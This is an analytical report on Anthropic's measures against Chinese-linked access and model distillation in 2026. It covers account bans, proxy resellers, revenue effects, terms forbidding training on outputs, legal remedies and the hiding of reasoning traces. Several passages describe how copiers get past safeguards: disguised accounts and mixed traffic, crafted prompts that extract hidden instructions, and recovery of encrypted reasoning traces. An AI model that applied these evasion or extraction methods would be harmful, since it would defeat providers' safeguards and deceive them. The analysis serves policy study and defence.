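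Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year, according to *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese-language history of Claude bans (袁, 2026). Users filed 398,000 appeals over the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 decisions, or about 11%. The ban total is close to useless as a measure of how well the bar on China works, because it has no breakdown by cause and presumably includes a lot of spam and other abuse. Anthropic has tied only tens of thousands of banned accounts to distillation.

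Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking the rules, and 袁 reports that it has banned some copying accounts within two hours of the activity starting. The effect of a ban depends on how much a copier collects before the account closes. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators in June, the average was about 1,150 exchanges per account. At that rate, a copier needs roughly 870 accounts to collect a million exchanges. If faster bans halved the yield, the copier would need 1,740. At an illustrative price of $20 per account, the bill would rise from about $17,000 to $35,000, which a large developer would barely notice. Bans delay a copier only when sellers cannot supply new accounts fast enough.

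### Why proxy resellers survive

A proxy reseller, or transfer station, buys or creates accounts, sends many customers' requests through them and returns the replies. The model's owner sees the reseller's accounts and network addresses instead of the customers'. CNAS found resellers' infrastructure concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore, and the largest Claude seller on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions. One reseller lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses. Since identity checks began, sellers have also advertised accounts that have passed them.

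The size of the market is uncertain. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, gives 80,000 servers in the headline and over 10,800 in the summary, but the two figures may count different things. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports an estimate by an occupant of a Beijing office building that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude and similar models. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (October 2026) described rapid growth. Many relay customers want help with programming, and SCSP cautions that not all are distilling, so the resale trade itself is weak evidence of copying.

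Those ordinary customers make the copiers harder to find. According to CNAS, companies look for suspicious traffic in four ways: who the customer claims to be, where the connection comes from, how the account behaves over time and what the prompts ask for. A reseller can disguise the identity and the connection, and mixing copying with everyday requests makes an account's behaviour look more normal. But a reseller can't hide the prompts, because the model needs them to respond. Anthropic can therefore detect copying from the prompts even when it doesn't know who is behind the account. Prompts are much less useful for enforcing an ownership rule, because a programmer in Shanghai and one in Seattle may ask for help with the same bug.

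Enforcement also misses people who make little effort to hide. 袁 describes a user whose computer was set to Shanghai time and the Chinese language, and whose saved Claude profile gave their location as mainland China. All three of that user's accounts still worked in October 2026, while another user lost a new account a minute after paying for it. Anthropic earned about 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from customers it later found in breach of its policies or terms, a group that includes violators of every kind, in any country.

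### Denying use and denying training data

Anthropic bars Chinese-controlled companies from Claude to stop them from using it in their work and products and from training rival models on it. The bar is better at preventing the first, at least among companies that want to do business openly. These companies need a contract, invoices and reliable service, and they lose most of what they were paying for when Anthropic refuses them. They could buy access through a reseller, but the reseller could read any trade secrets in their prompts.

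A developer copying a model needs a large amount of the model's output, which it can collect in bursts through several accounts and keep after Anthropic closes the accounts. It can also buy the output from data vendors, as SenseTime did. It is hard to stop developers from training on this output without also stopping ordinary use, because a reseller could save an innocent customer's exchanges and sell them to a developer.

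The reports about Ant Group and ByteDance show that the bar does not fully prevent even ordinary use. Keeping a Chinese bank's customer-service software off Claude does not lengthen follower lag. The bar on use can affect the lag where AI developers rely on Claude for research and programming, but those developers have strong reasons to regain access.

A simple cost comparison explains why some customers leave and others return in disguise. Let V be what the US model is worth to a customer beyond the best permitted alternative, C the cost of disguised access, p the probability of a ban and L the loss that a ban causes. Disguise pays when

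V > C + pL.

In an invented example, Claude is worth $100,000 a year more than a Chinese model to a company that runs a shopping assistant. Disguised access costs $20,000, and there is a 50% chance of a ban that would break the product and cost the company $300,000. The expected cost is $170,000, which exceeds Claude's extra value, so the company switches. It might choose a Chinese model or, if it operates abroad, another American one. For a copier, Claude's extra value might be $1 million and disguised access might cost $100,000. A ban costs the copier perhaps $50,000 in replacement accounts, because it keeps the outputs it has already saved. Even if a ban is certain, the total cost is only $150,000, so the copier comes back.

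Individual programmers often come back after a ban too. Many rely on Claude's coding tools every day, and they may lose little more than a subscription fee and some old conversations. Their demand keeps resellers in business, and copiers can hide their own requests among these users' traffic.

Raising the risk of a ban therefore mainly drives away customers who depend on steady service, and they are the least likely to be copying the model. To slow copiers, Anthropic has to limit how much output they can get from each account or make new accounts harder to get. For example, it could cap a new business customer's usage until it has verified who owns the business, though honest start-ups would also have to wait.

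## What does refusing Chinese-linked customers cost?

When Anthropic announced its ownership rule in September 2025, an executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Decoder reported that the executive accepted some of this business would go to competitors. This was a forecast by an interested party, and Anthropic does not seem to have published how much revenue it actually lost.

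### The estimate against revenue

Press reports of the estimate do not give a period, but it was probably annual. Anthropic's revenue at the time can be worked out from later figures. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, gives the total for the third quarter of 2026, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the growth rate. Growth of 1,127% means that revenue multiplied by 12.27, so in the third quarter of 2025 it was

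$16.8 billion ÷ 12.27 ≈ $1.4 billion.

The table uses a range of $100 million to $300 million a year for "low hundreds of millions". Run-rate revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a full year.

| Anthropic's revenue | Annual rate | Expected loss as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025, times four | About $5.5 billion | 1.8 to 5.5% |
| Run rate at the end of 2025 | About $9 billion | 1.1 to 3.3% |
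| Run rate on 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | 0.1 to 0.4% |

The $9 billion comes from Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, which cautions that Anthropic appears to count some sales through cloud partners in full, while its peers count only their own share. The $81 billion comes from a regulatory filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The run rate rose by $10 billion in October, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). That is about $320 million a day, so one day's growth made up for the yearly loss the executive expected.

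The last row of the table probably understates the loss, because the refused customers would also have bought more over time. If their spending had grown as fast as everyone else's, Anthropic would now be giving up $1.5 billion to $4.4 billion a year. That estimate may be too high, since Chinese groups were already choosing domestic models. Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked on AI in China, told AFP that the immediate effect "may be modest" for that reason, TRT World reported. The lost profit is also smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic doesn't have to supply computing power to these customers. If it is short of chips, it can sell that capacity to someone else.

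### Barred customers and detected copiers

Anthropic disclosed a second loss on 12 October 2026. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), the company said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers and called the lost revenue meaningful. It gave no dollar figure. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that new safeguards have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

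If Claude Opus 4.6's list prices are a fair guide, each trillion tokens would be worth roughly $5 million if all were input and $25 million if all were output. Even nine trillion output tokens would come to $225 million, or less than 0.3% of Anthropic's October revenue run rate. A volume near one trillion tokens is plausible, since the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba between May and July would contain about 755 billion tokens at 5,000 tokens per exchange.

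This loss and the executive's estimate measure different things, so adding them together would be misleading. A company barred for its ownership might have paid for years to use Claude in its own products, and Anthropic gives up that income whether or not the company ever meant to copy anything. A detected copier was already breaking the rules, and the access it paid for would have helped build a competing model, so refusing its money may leave Anthropic better off in the long run.

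Both figures may also be too high. The executive's estimate overstates the loss if barred customers return through resellers and keep paying. The count of refused tokens may include the same demand several times, since a copier can resend a blocked request from another account. Some of the refused traffic may even have been unprofitable. When resellers offer discounts by sharing flat-fee subscriptions among many users, Anthropic may spend more on computing than it collects.

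### Where the refused customers went

The best-documented case is Trae, ByteDance's AI coding tool, whose international version is based in Singapore. Anthropic's ownership rule took effect immediately in September 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*, but Trae did not tell its users it was dropping Claude until 4 November. GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025) reports that Trae's email offered two American models as replacements, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two Chinese ones, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1. Tencent's coding tool also removed Claude.

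Trae's international users were not necessarily Chinese, and many could presumably have bought Claude directly or through another coding tool, so Anthropic may have kept some of the demand that Trae used to bring in. ByteDance lost a selling point, but Trae stayed in business.

Chinese developers competed for the displaced customers. Zhipu published a "Claude API User Migration Plan", according to *China’s AI Ban by Claude* (2025), a post on the personal blog Jin Daily AI Trivia. Customers only had to change the web address to which their software sent requests. Zhipu offered them 20 million free tokens, then a plan with three times the usage at a seventh of Claude's cost. Even at Opus 4.6's output price, the free tokens would be worth $500, enough to test a product but far too little to run one. Switching back is also easy, so Zhipu could lose these customers just as quickly if Anthropic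 let them back in.

Many staff at large Chinese companies kept using Claude. Ant gave employees corporate accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, which summarises a Financial Times report. In 2026, ByteDance began reimbursing engineers for personal Claude subscriptions, though it did not provide access itself. A Chinese commentator translated in ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?* described big technology firms' attitude to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, as "secretly use it". Anthropic still earned some revenue from these users, though probably less than it would have from company-wide contracts.

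According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*, Alibaba banned its own employees from using Claude Code after reports that the tool contained hidden code that could flag users who were in China or linked to a Chinese AI developer. An Anthropic employee said the code was an experiment from March meant to stop account abuse. Whatever its purpose, the code gave companies that had no plans to copy Claude a reason to distrust Anthropic's software.

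### Checks, nervous customers and lost sight

Anthropic has not published how much it costs to check who owns a customer. It had more than 300,000 business customers when it announced the rule, according to RTÉ. If each check cost $500 in staff time and company records, a figure chosen for illustration, checking 300,000 customers would cost $150 million, about as much as the revenue the executive expected to lose. Checking only the 11,900 customers that were each paying over $100,000 a year by October 2026 would cost about $6 million. This cheaper approach would work reasonably well for enforcing the ownership rule, since a large Chinese-owned buyer would probably spend more than $100,000 a year. It would do little against copiers, who spread their requests over thousands of small accounts.

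Customers in other countries may worry that they could be cut off next. A software company in Singapore could lose Claude if a Chinese investor bought a majority of its shares, so it has a reason to keep a second supplier ready. The bigger shock came in June 2026, when US export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for every customer. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) pointed out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their best models. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might drift towards domestic models, though he thought Europe had no real alternative. In the registration statement for its share sale, Anthropic warns investors that similar restrictions could recur and last longer, according to Zhou's *The China Clause* (2026).

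Anthropic's total run rate shows no sign that many foreign customers left after June. It rose from just over $65 billion in July to $81 billion at the end of October. But companies usually take longer than four months to replace a supplier they depend on, and rapid growth in the United States could hide losses elsewhere. Company policies are also not the only source of this risk, since Anthropic's ownership rule alone would not have cut off a German bank.

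Finally, Anthropic loses information by refusing these customers. It can see what a Chinese-owned customer uses Claude for when the customer has an account in its own name. If the customer moves to a reseller, Anthropic sees the same prompts mixed with other people's, and if it moves to a Chinese model, Anthropic sees nothing. According to its registration statement, Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" in September 2025 that a Chinese state-supported group had used Claude Code in attempts to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic could investigate because the hackers were using its model. But an ordinary business customer would rarely reveal anything so serious, and these hackers had no right to an account anyway. Most of what Anthropic loses is a general picture of how Chinese companies use AI, which might be more valuable to US officials than to Anthropic.

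### Does the refusal pay, or does it fund rivals?

The argument for refusing is that Anthropic comes out ahead if doing so protects even a small share of its revenue. If copied models took 1% of its October run rate, it would lose $810 million a year, nearly three times the top of the executive's range. Zhou reports that Anthropic told investors distillation could erode what sets its models apart and let competitors launch products at lower cost. The company also wants to keep Claude away from the Chinese military and intelligence services, an aim that does not depend on revenue. The growth figures for 2026 are consistent with this argument, since a company whose revenue multiplied by 12 in a year can afford to refuse these customers.

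Copiers mostly return under other names when Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers, but the comparison with $810 million assumes that refusal prevents copying. Anthropic therefore gives up most of the amount the executive estimated for very little extra follower lag. In return, it mainly gets a legal and practical basis for closing accounts, plus whatever the rule does to keep Claude out of Chinese military work.

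Critics of the refusal can argue that it hands Chinese developers paying customers when they most need them. A few hundred million dollars hardly matters to Anthropic, but it could finance a good deal of research at an independent company like Zhipu. Customers also steadily supply real tasks and complaints, which help a developer find where its model fails. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba have their own coding tools, and losing Claude gives them a stronger reason to improve the models behind those tools. The Next Web's *Beijing flagged Claude Code as a back door* reported that by August 2026 analysts expected Chinese programmers to move faster to domestic products, although the analysts were reacting to a Chinese government security warning and not to Anthropic's rule alone.

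The money involved is too small to support this argument. Suppose Anthropic lost $200 million a year and all of those customers moved to Zhipu. At a seventh of the price, the same usage would bring Zhipu about $29 million. Trae's choice of replacements suggests that some of the spending went instead to OpenAI and Google, US rivals that the policy isn't meant to slow. Customers who switched to a cheaper model would keep the difference, and some of them are AI developers themselves. ByteDance, for example, could put the money it saves on Claude into its own models.

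Anthropic's total revenue supports the claim that it can bear the loss, but doesn't show how much Chinese developers gained in users and experience. A better test would compare the share of AI spending by Chinese-owned companies outside China that went to Chinese models before September 2025 with the share a year later. There seem to be no published data that separate out these companies.

### Why a copier is a good customer

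A company that pays by the token to copy a model buys in bulk without needing a sales team, a long negotiation over discounts, or help integrating the model with its accounting system. Anthropic receives the money immediately, but the harm comes months later, when a competing model goes on sale. Even then, it is hard to tell which customers left because of the copying.

Anthropic earned 5 to 7% of its revenue from customers it later found in breach of its rules. At its third-quarter revenue, that share would be worth $840 million to $1.2 billion in three months. The group includes many customers who were not copying its models, but the figure shows how much a company could lose by enforcing its terms more strictly. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, a time when investors look closely at growth.

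Refusing a copier protects a company less if the copier can buy from another US company. Suppose a copier would pay Anthropic $1.6 million, the earlier high estimate for MiniMax's outputs, and half of that would be profit. Suppose also that the copied model would later cost US companies $10 million in profit, including $4 million of Anthropic's. If the copier can't get equally useful outputs elsewhere, Anthropic gives up $800,000 to save $4 million. If there is a 90% chance that it can, refusing saves Anthropic only $400,000 on average. Anthropic would then make more by continuing to sell, even though US companies as a group would gain if all of them refused.

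Anthropic acknowledged this problem in October. 许 reports Anthropic's view that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers, and that copiers can move to less protected models. A billing change may weaken the incentive to do nothing. Since 24 September Anthropic has again been charging for requests that its safeguards block, as long as the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, so copiers pay for failed attempts and Anthropic loses less by stopping them. Honest customers also pay when the safeguard blocks them by mistake.

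## Do terms against training on outputs have force?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. OpenAI's terms of 14 March 2023, the day it released GPT-4, already included this ban (OpenAI, 2023), but it did not prevent the copying that US companies reported in 2026. Such a ban can still slow a rival if a company can enforce it in court or if it makes other measures possible.

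### What the clauses forbid

Individuals who use ChatGPT agree to OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), while businesses sign a separate agreement. Google (2026) has general terms for all its services, and its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) add rules for developers. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, has published the terms for Meta's API.

| Terms | What customers may not do | Exceptions in the clause |
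|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals | Use outputs to "develop models that compete with OpenAI" | None |
| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025) | The same | Classifiers and similar tools that the customer does not distribute or sell; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic, businesses | "build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models | What Anthropic expressly approves |
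| Google, general (July 2026) | Use outputs to "develop machine learning models or related AI technology" | None |
| Google, Gemini API (2024) | "develop models that compete with the Services" | None |
| Meta, API (July 2026) | "train, fine-tune, distill, or otherwise improve or create" a competing model | Written permission |

Google's general clause is the broadest, because it covers models that do not compete with Google's. Where a service's own terms conflict with the general terms, the service's terms take priority, so a Gemini API customer can argue that only the narrower ban applies. Google could answer that the terms do not conflict, since a customer can obey both. Meta also forbids customers to collect outputs systematically for a competing model's training set, so it can show a breach without proving that any training took place.

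It is often hard to tell which products compete with a company whose model can do almost any task involving text. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools for summarising, searching or sorting text, but not general chatbots. It also forbids using outputs as "training targets", the answers a model learns to reproduce. A developer training a summariser on Claude's summaries would normally use them as training targets, so the page both allows and forbids the same project.

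Open-weight licences are usually more permissive. Meta lets developers train on the outputs of its Llama models, provided that the name of any model they distribute starts with "Llama". Before July 2024, its licences banned using Llama's outputs to improve other companies' language models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone distil it.

### Contract and copyright

To sue for breach of contract, a company has to show that the defendant agreed to its terms. Copiers often use accounts that resellers opened under false names, so the other party to the contract may be a reseller in Hong Kong rather than the developer that trained on the outputs.

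The claim is weaker against someone who got the outputs from a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers own their outputs. Hartford argues in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses* that an owner can therefore publish them under an open licence, and that OpenAI's restriction does not bind people who later obtain them. By that argument, SenseTime broke no promise to Anthropic when it bought other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. Anthropic also forbids customers to help anyone else train a competing model, so it could pursue the customers who passed the conversations on, if it could find them and prove they knew the purpose.

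A company that wins may still recover little. Anthropic's business terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators in June, the average account had about 1,150 exchanges. At 5,000 tokens per exchange and Opus 4.6's output price, the fees would be

1,150 × 5,000 × $25 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $144 per account,

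or about $3.6 million for all 25,000 accounts. California law, which governs most of these contracts, does not let a party limit liability for its own fraud, so Anthropic might escape the cap by proving that the copiers lied to open their accounts. OpenAI's business agreement protects it better. A customer who breaks the training ban can owe OpenAI its lost profits, and the overall cap does not apply to wilful misconduct.

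Copyright law can also defeat a contract claim. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts it did not own. OpenAI and Anthropic do not own their customers' outputs either. But a paying customer has made them a more direct promise than Bright Data made to X, which may be enough for a court to treat their claims differently.

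AI labs would probably fail if they claimed copyright in their models' outputs. US copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in March 2025 when it upheld the refusal to register an image that listed an AI system as its only author. The US Copyright Office generally does not count writing a prompt as authorship, so most model outputs have no copyright owner. If an output does have one, it is probably the customer, because OpenAI assigns customers whatever rights it has. Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms, so it could claim to have kept the rights in a copier's outputs, but those outputs would rarely be protected by copyright. Chinese law might be worse for Anthropic. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a person who had generated an image with an AI tool owned the copyright, and on that reasoning a copier might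 own the copyright in Claude's answers.

### Trade secrets and computer fraud

A trade secret has to be secret, but AI companies sell their models' ordinary answers to the public. The federal trade-secret statute also permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it.

Hidden reasoning fits the statute better. OpenAI takes steps to conceal it, rivals would benefit from it, and the statute treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. The 16,000 extraction requests that OpenAI reported in September might therefore support a stronger suit than millions of ordinary exchanges. OpenEvidence, a US company with a medical question-answering model, made a similar argument when it sued its Canadian rival Pathway Medical in February 2025. It accused Pathway of posing as a medical professional and using crafted prompts to extract the model's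 hidden instructions. A court might be less willing to protect a reasoning trace, which the model generates anew for each request, than a fixed set of instructions written by people.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalises access to a computer without authorisation. Breaking terms of service is usually not enough to violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are entitled to see information do not violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. CNAS argues, however, that copiers who use fraudulent credentials may be violating the Act and committing wire fraud.

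If Anthropic formally warned Moonshot to stop, it would have a stronger claim over any accounts Moonshot used afterwards. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop.

Microsoft sued the operators of a transfer station in December 2024. CNAS says the operators resold stolen credentials for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and that customers used the models to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group depended on, but CNAS warns that such operators can start again under new company names. The case was also easier than a distillation case would be, because it concerned stolen credentials and abusive images.

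### Reaching a defendant in China

No treaty obliges Chinese courts to enforce American judgments, and they have rarely done so. They are more likely to enforce arbitration awards, because China belongs to the New York Convention, whose members agree to enforce awards made in other countries. Anthropic and OpenAI both require arbitration of most contract disputes, usually in San Francisco, and arbitration may be their best way to reach assets in China. But a Chinese court can refuse to enforce an award against a developer that never agreed to arbitrate, and the company that did agree may be a reseller with no assets.

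A US company could collect damages more easily from Alibaba than from DeepSeek, because Alibaba does far more business outside China. But if Anthropic sued, it might have to explain in court how it traced the accounts, which would help copiers avoid detection.

### What terms do without a court

The terms are more useful as grounds for closing accounts. Anthropic accepts no liability for the losses a suspension causes a customer. This reduces the financial risk to Anthropic of banning accounts, but leaves an honest business with little recourse if it is banned by mistake. Like Anthropic, Meta is less able to enforce its terms on other companies' cloud platforms, where it does not receive customers' prompts or outputs, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

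Terms also help officials distinguish illicit copying from ordinary use. CNAS counts bypassing a provider's contractual controls as unauthorised access. Johnson quotes Kratsios as supporting "legitimate" distillation to make smaller models while condemning covert, industrial-scale copying. A bill in Congress would penalise "unauthorized" extraction of model capabilities.

Punishing breaches of companies' terms gives companies some say over what the government punishes, and Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice. CNAS limits its definition to large-scale copying for foreign adversaries, which leaves out an American student who trains a small model on Gemini's answers. A law without those limits could make it an offence to breach Google's very broad clause.

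### The people who obey

The terms mainly burden those who would never open thousands of fake accounts, such as universities and start-ups. These organizations operate under their own names, and a start-up's investors and customers may ask where its training data came from.

In March 2023 a Stanford team trained Alpaca, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model, on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, which cost less than $500 to generate. The team prohibited commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms banned using outputs to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Education Terms* contain the same ban. Databricks, a US data company, used Alpaca's examples for its Dolly model, then had more than 5,000 employees help write 15,000 replacements by hand so that businesses could use the next version.

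A start-up could get 10,000 worked solutions of 5,000 tokens each from Opus 4.6 for about $1,250. Human experts charging $50 per solution, the same illustrative figure as before, would cost $500,000. But a start-up that obeyed the terms would probably use an open-weight teacher instead, so its loss would be the difference in quality between that teacher and the best closed model. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so American terms encourage American developers to train on the outputs of Chinese models. The model router OpenRouter has a setting that sends requests only to models whose owners allow distillation. CNAS notes that using it is voluntary, so it does not restrain a determined copier.

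Companies do grant permission to train on outputs, mostly on terms that suit them. OpenAI offers tools for distilling its models, and its business agreement lets customers use outputs to customise models that OpenAI itself provides. This helps a business that wants a cheaper model, but not an academic who wants to publish the weights. Anthropic requires written permission, and its help page gives no criteria or procedure for getting it. None of the clauses in the table exempts academic research. An exemption for small models trained on a limited number of outputs would do these companies very little harm, since a Chinese developer at the frontier needs far more data.

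### The charge of inconsistency

Critics object that the companies forbid others to do what they did themselves. Johnson writes that American developers trained their models largely on text from the open internet, and the critics say the developers took almost all of it without consent or payment. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits make the same complaint.

The companies' terms are sometimes one-sided too. Meta's July 2026 terms let it train on the prompts and outputs of customers who used its API for free, but barred those customers from training a competing model on the same outputs. In August it applied this arrangement to discounted models instead. Meta (2026) also disclosed that it had trained its Muse Spark model partly on data from "a collection of generative AI models", without specifying which ones. Anthropic's commercial terms are more even-handed, since they bar it from training on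 business customers' content.

Developers reply that training on published text is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled that training Claude on books Anthropic had bought was fair use. The judge did not excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Anthropic argues that those who distill its models use its infrastructure and investment to build direct competitors, and that the copied models lack its safety measures.

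This reply is right that lying about one's identity to get an account is different from reading a public web page, and a company can reasonably object to the deception whatever data it trained its own models on. Its argument about investment is weaker, because authors and newspapers also invested in their work and also fear competition from the models. The fair-use defence could even help distillers. If training on a novel transforms it enough to need no permission, a Chinese developer can argue the same about training on Claude's answers. American companies therefore have good reason to base their complaints on contracts and fraud instead of copyright.

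### How much delay do terms add?

On their own, the terms probably add almost nothing to follower lag. In April 2025, two years after OpenAI's ban appeared, Alibaba researchers reported training models on GPT-4 outputs. Alibaba, a large company with business abroad, is unlikely to have let them publish this if it feared a lawsuit.

A court victory against such a company might lead others to stop describing the practice in papers and to keep their own names off the accounts, and some might train on outputs from open-weight models instead. The independent developers would have less to lose, and they could keep buying outputs from data vendors, whose contracts with Anthropic, if any, do not bind the buyer.

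## How much does hiding reasoning slow a copier, and what does it cost users?

A company can hide its model's reasoning from everyone, including people who never agreed to a contract with it. Resellers and data vendors then have no reasoning to pass on. US companies have hidden their models' reasoning in stages since 2024, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of what a copier loses as a result. Honest customers can't see the reasoning either, and some of them relied on it.

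### Why a trace teaches more than an answer

A student model learns to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Training reduces a quantity called the loss,

loss = −Σ log P(token | question and earlier tokens),

which is high when the student gives a low probability to the tokens the teacher wrote. Suppose the question is how many pencils there are in three boxes of 12 plus five loose ones. A copier with only the answer can train the student to predict "41", but the student has to discover the method for itself. If the copier also has the trace, "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 + 5 = 41", the student practises each step, and each step makes the next one easier to predict. DeepSeek's samples for distilling R1 averaged about 5,400 tokens, so each one gave the student thousands of predictions to practise.

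A trace also shows how the teacher plans and rechecks doubtful results. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that a student picks this up. The paper ranked the sentences in 128 traces by how strongly each model attended to them later in the trace, once for the teacher and once for the student, Llama-3.2-3B. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 to 0.78 after the student trained on the teacher's traces. This modest increase suggests that the student learned something about which steps matter.

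Hiding the reasoning deprives a copier of less when the rest of the output is long. An agent's clicks, commands and file edits have to stay visible because the customer's software carries them out. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained student models to use websites by copying a teacher model. A student that saw the teacher's reasoning and actions completed 41.5% of the tasks in WebArena, a test on simulated websites, compared with 33.6% for one that saw only the actions. The gap was far wider on the grade-school word problems in *The Distillation Game*, where students that didn't see the reasoning had little more than a number to learn from.

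In the website experiment, the student did worse when trained on shortened reasoning than on no reasoning at all. It scored 31.0% when the researchers cut each block of reasoning to 500 characters and 26.8% when they cut it to 250, perhaps because it had learned to break off mid-thought. A copier can avoid this by deleting the fragments and training on the actions alone, so a company that hides or shortens its model's reasoning cannot count on pushing a competent copier's score below that level.

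### How companies closed off the reasoning

OpenAI hid the full reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, when it launched a preview in September 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. It shows customers model-written summaries of the reasoning for its o-series models. Anthropic displayed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 but switched to summaries with Claude 4 a few months later.

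Companies have also removed other features that a copier could use. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that many providers have stopped or limited the release of token probabilities, and that since Claude Opus 4.6 Anthropic no longer lets customers write the opening words of the model's reply. The paper also describes two measures revealed by a leak of Claude Code's source code. Anthropic was summarising the reasoning between the tool's actions and silently adding descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions. A copier that recorded those sessions would presumably have taught its own model about tools that do not exist.

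In a long conversation, the model needs its full earlier reasoning, not just a summary, to carry on with a task. The customer's software sends the whole conversation back with each new request, so Anthropic gives the customer the full reasoning in an encrypted form, which it calls a thinking block. The customer can store the block and send it back but cannot read it. Encryption alone did not keep the reasoning secret. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* describes how researchers recovered hidden traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models in 2026, before the companies made fixes.

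One such fix is "preserved thinking", which Anthropic began to enforce for new accounts in 2026. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes the check.

1. Claude answers a request, and the API returns the answer with an encrypted thinking block.
2. The customer's software adds a new message and sends everything back, including the block, the earlier messages, the instructions and the list of tools.
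3. The API compares everything that came before the block with what was there when Claude produced it.
4. If the two match, Claude can read its earlier reasoning. If they differ, the API returns an error, or removes the block and lets Claude answer without it if the developer has chosen that option.

The check applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse among them. The exemption for older accounts spares long-standing customers some work but gives resellers a reason to collect and sell old accounts.

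On four of these models, including Fable 5.2, a thinking block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. A copier that loses an account therefore can't easily continue its saved conversations from a new one. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI's API similarly drops the hidden reasoning that follows a message if the customer changes that message. OpenAI also scans the requests its models send to outside tools for reasoning.

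### What a student loses without full traces

Anthropic compared a student model trained on Claude's full traces with one trained on summaries, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems in which a model has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Anthropic reported scores of 80.4% (402 problems) with full traces and 71.8% (359 problems) with summaries, so the student trained on summaries failed 44% more often.

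The 8.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to the choice of test problems. With 500 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 percentage points, less than a third of the gap. But training the same student twice can also give different scores, and repeated runs would show how much of the gap comes from that.

The difference between the two scores shows how much full traces add to summaries. To estimate how much of the value of Claude's reasoning the summaries still give away, we would also need the same student's score with Claude's answers and actions alone. The table below uses three invented values for that baseline.

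| Score with answers and actions alone | Gain from full traces | Gain from summaries | Share of the gain that summaries remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.4 points | 31.8 points | 21% |
| 60% | 20.4 points | 11.8 points | 42% |
| 70% | 10.4 points | 1.8 points | 83% |

If the baseline is near 70%, summaries already hide most of what a student could learn from the reasoning. They reveal most of it if the baseline is near 40%, and Anthropic would then gain more by withholding the summaries too. The student's score before training on any of Claude's output also matters, because it limits how much the traces could add. If that score was already 70%, even a perfect copy of the traces would have added only about 10 points.

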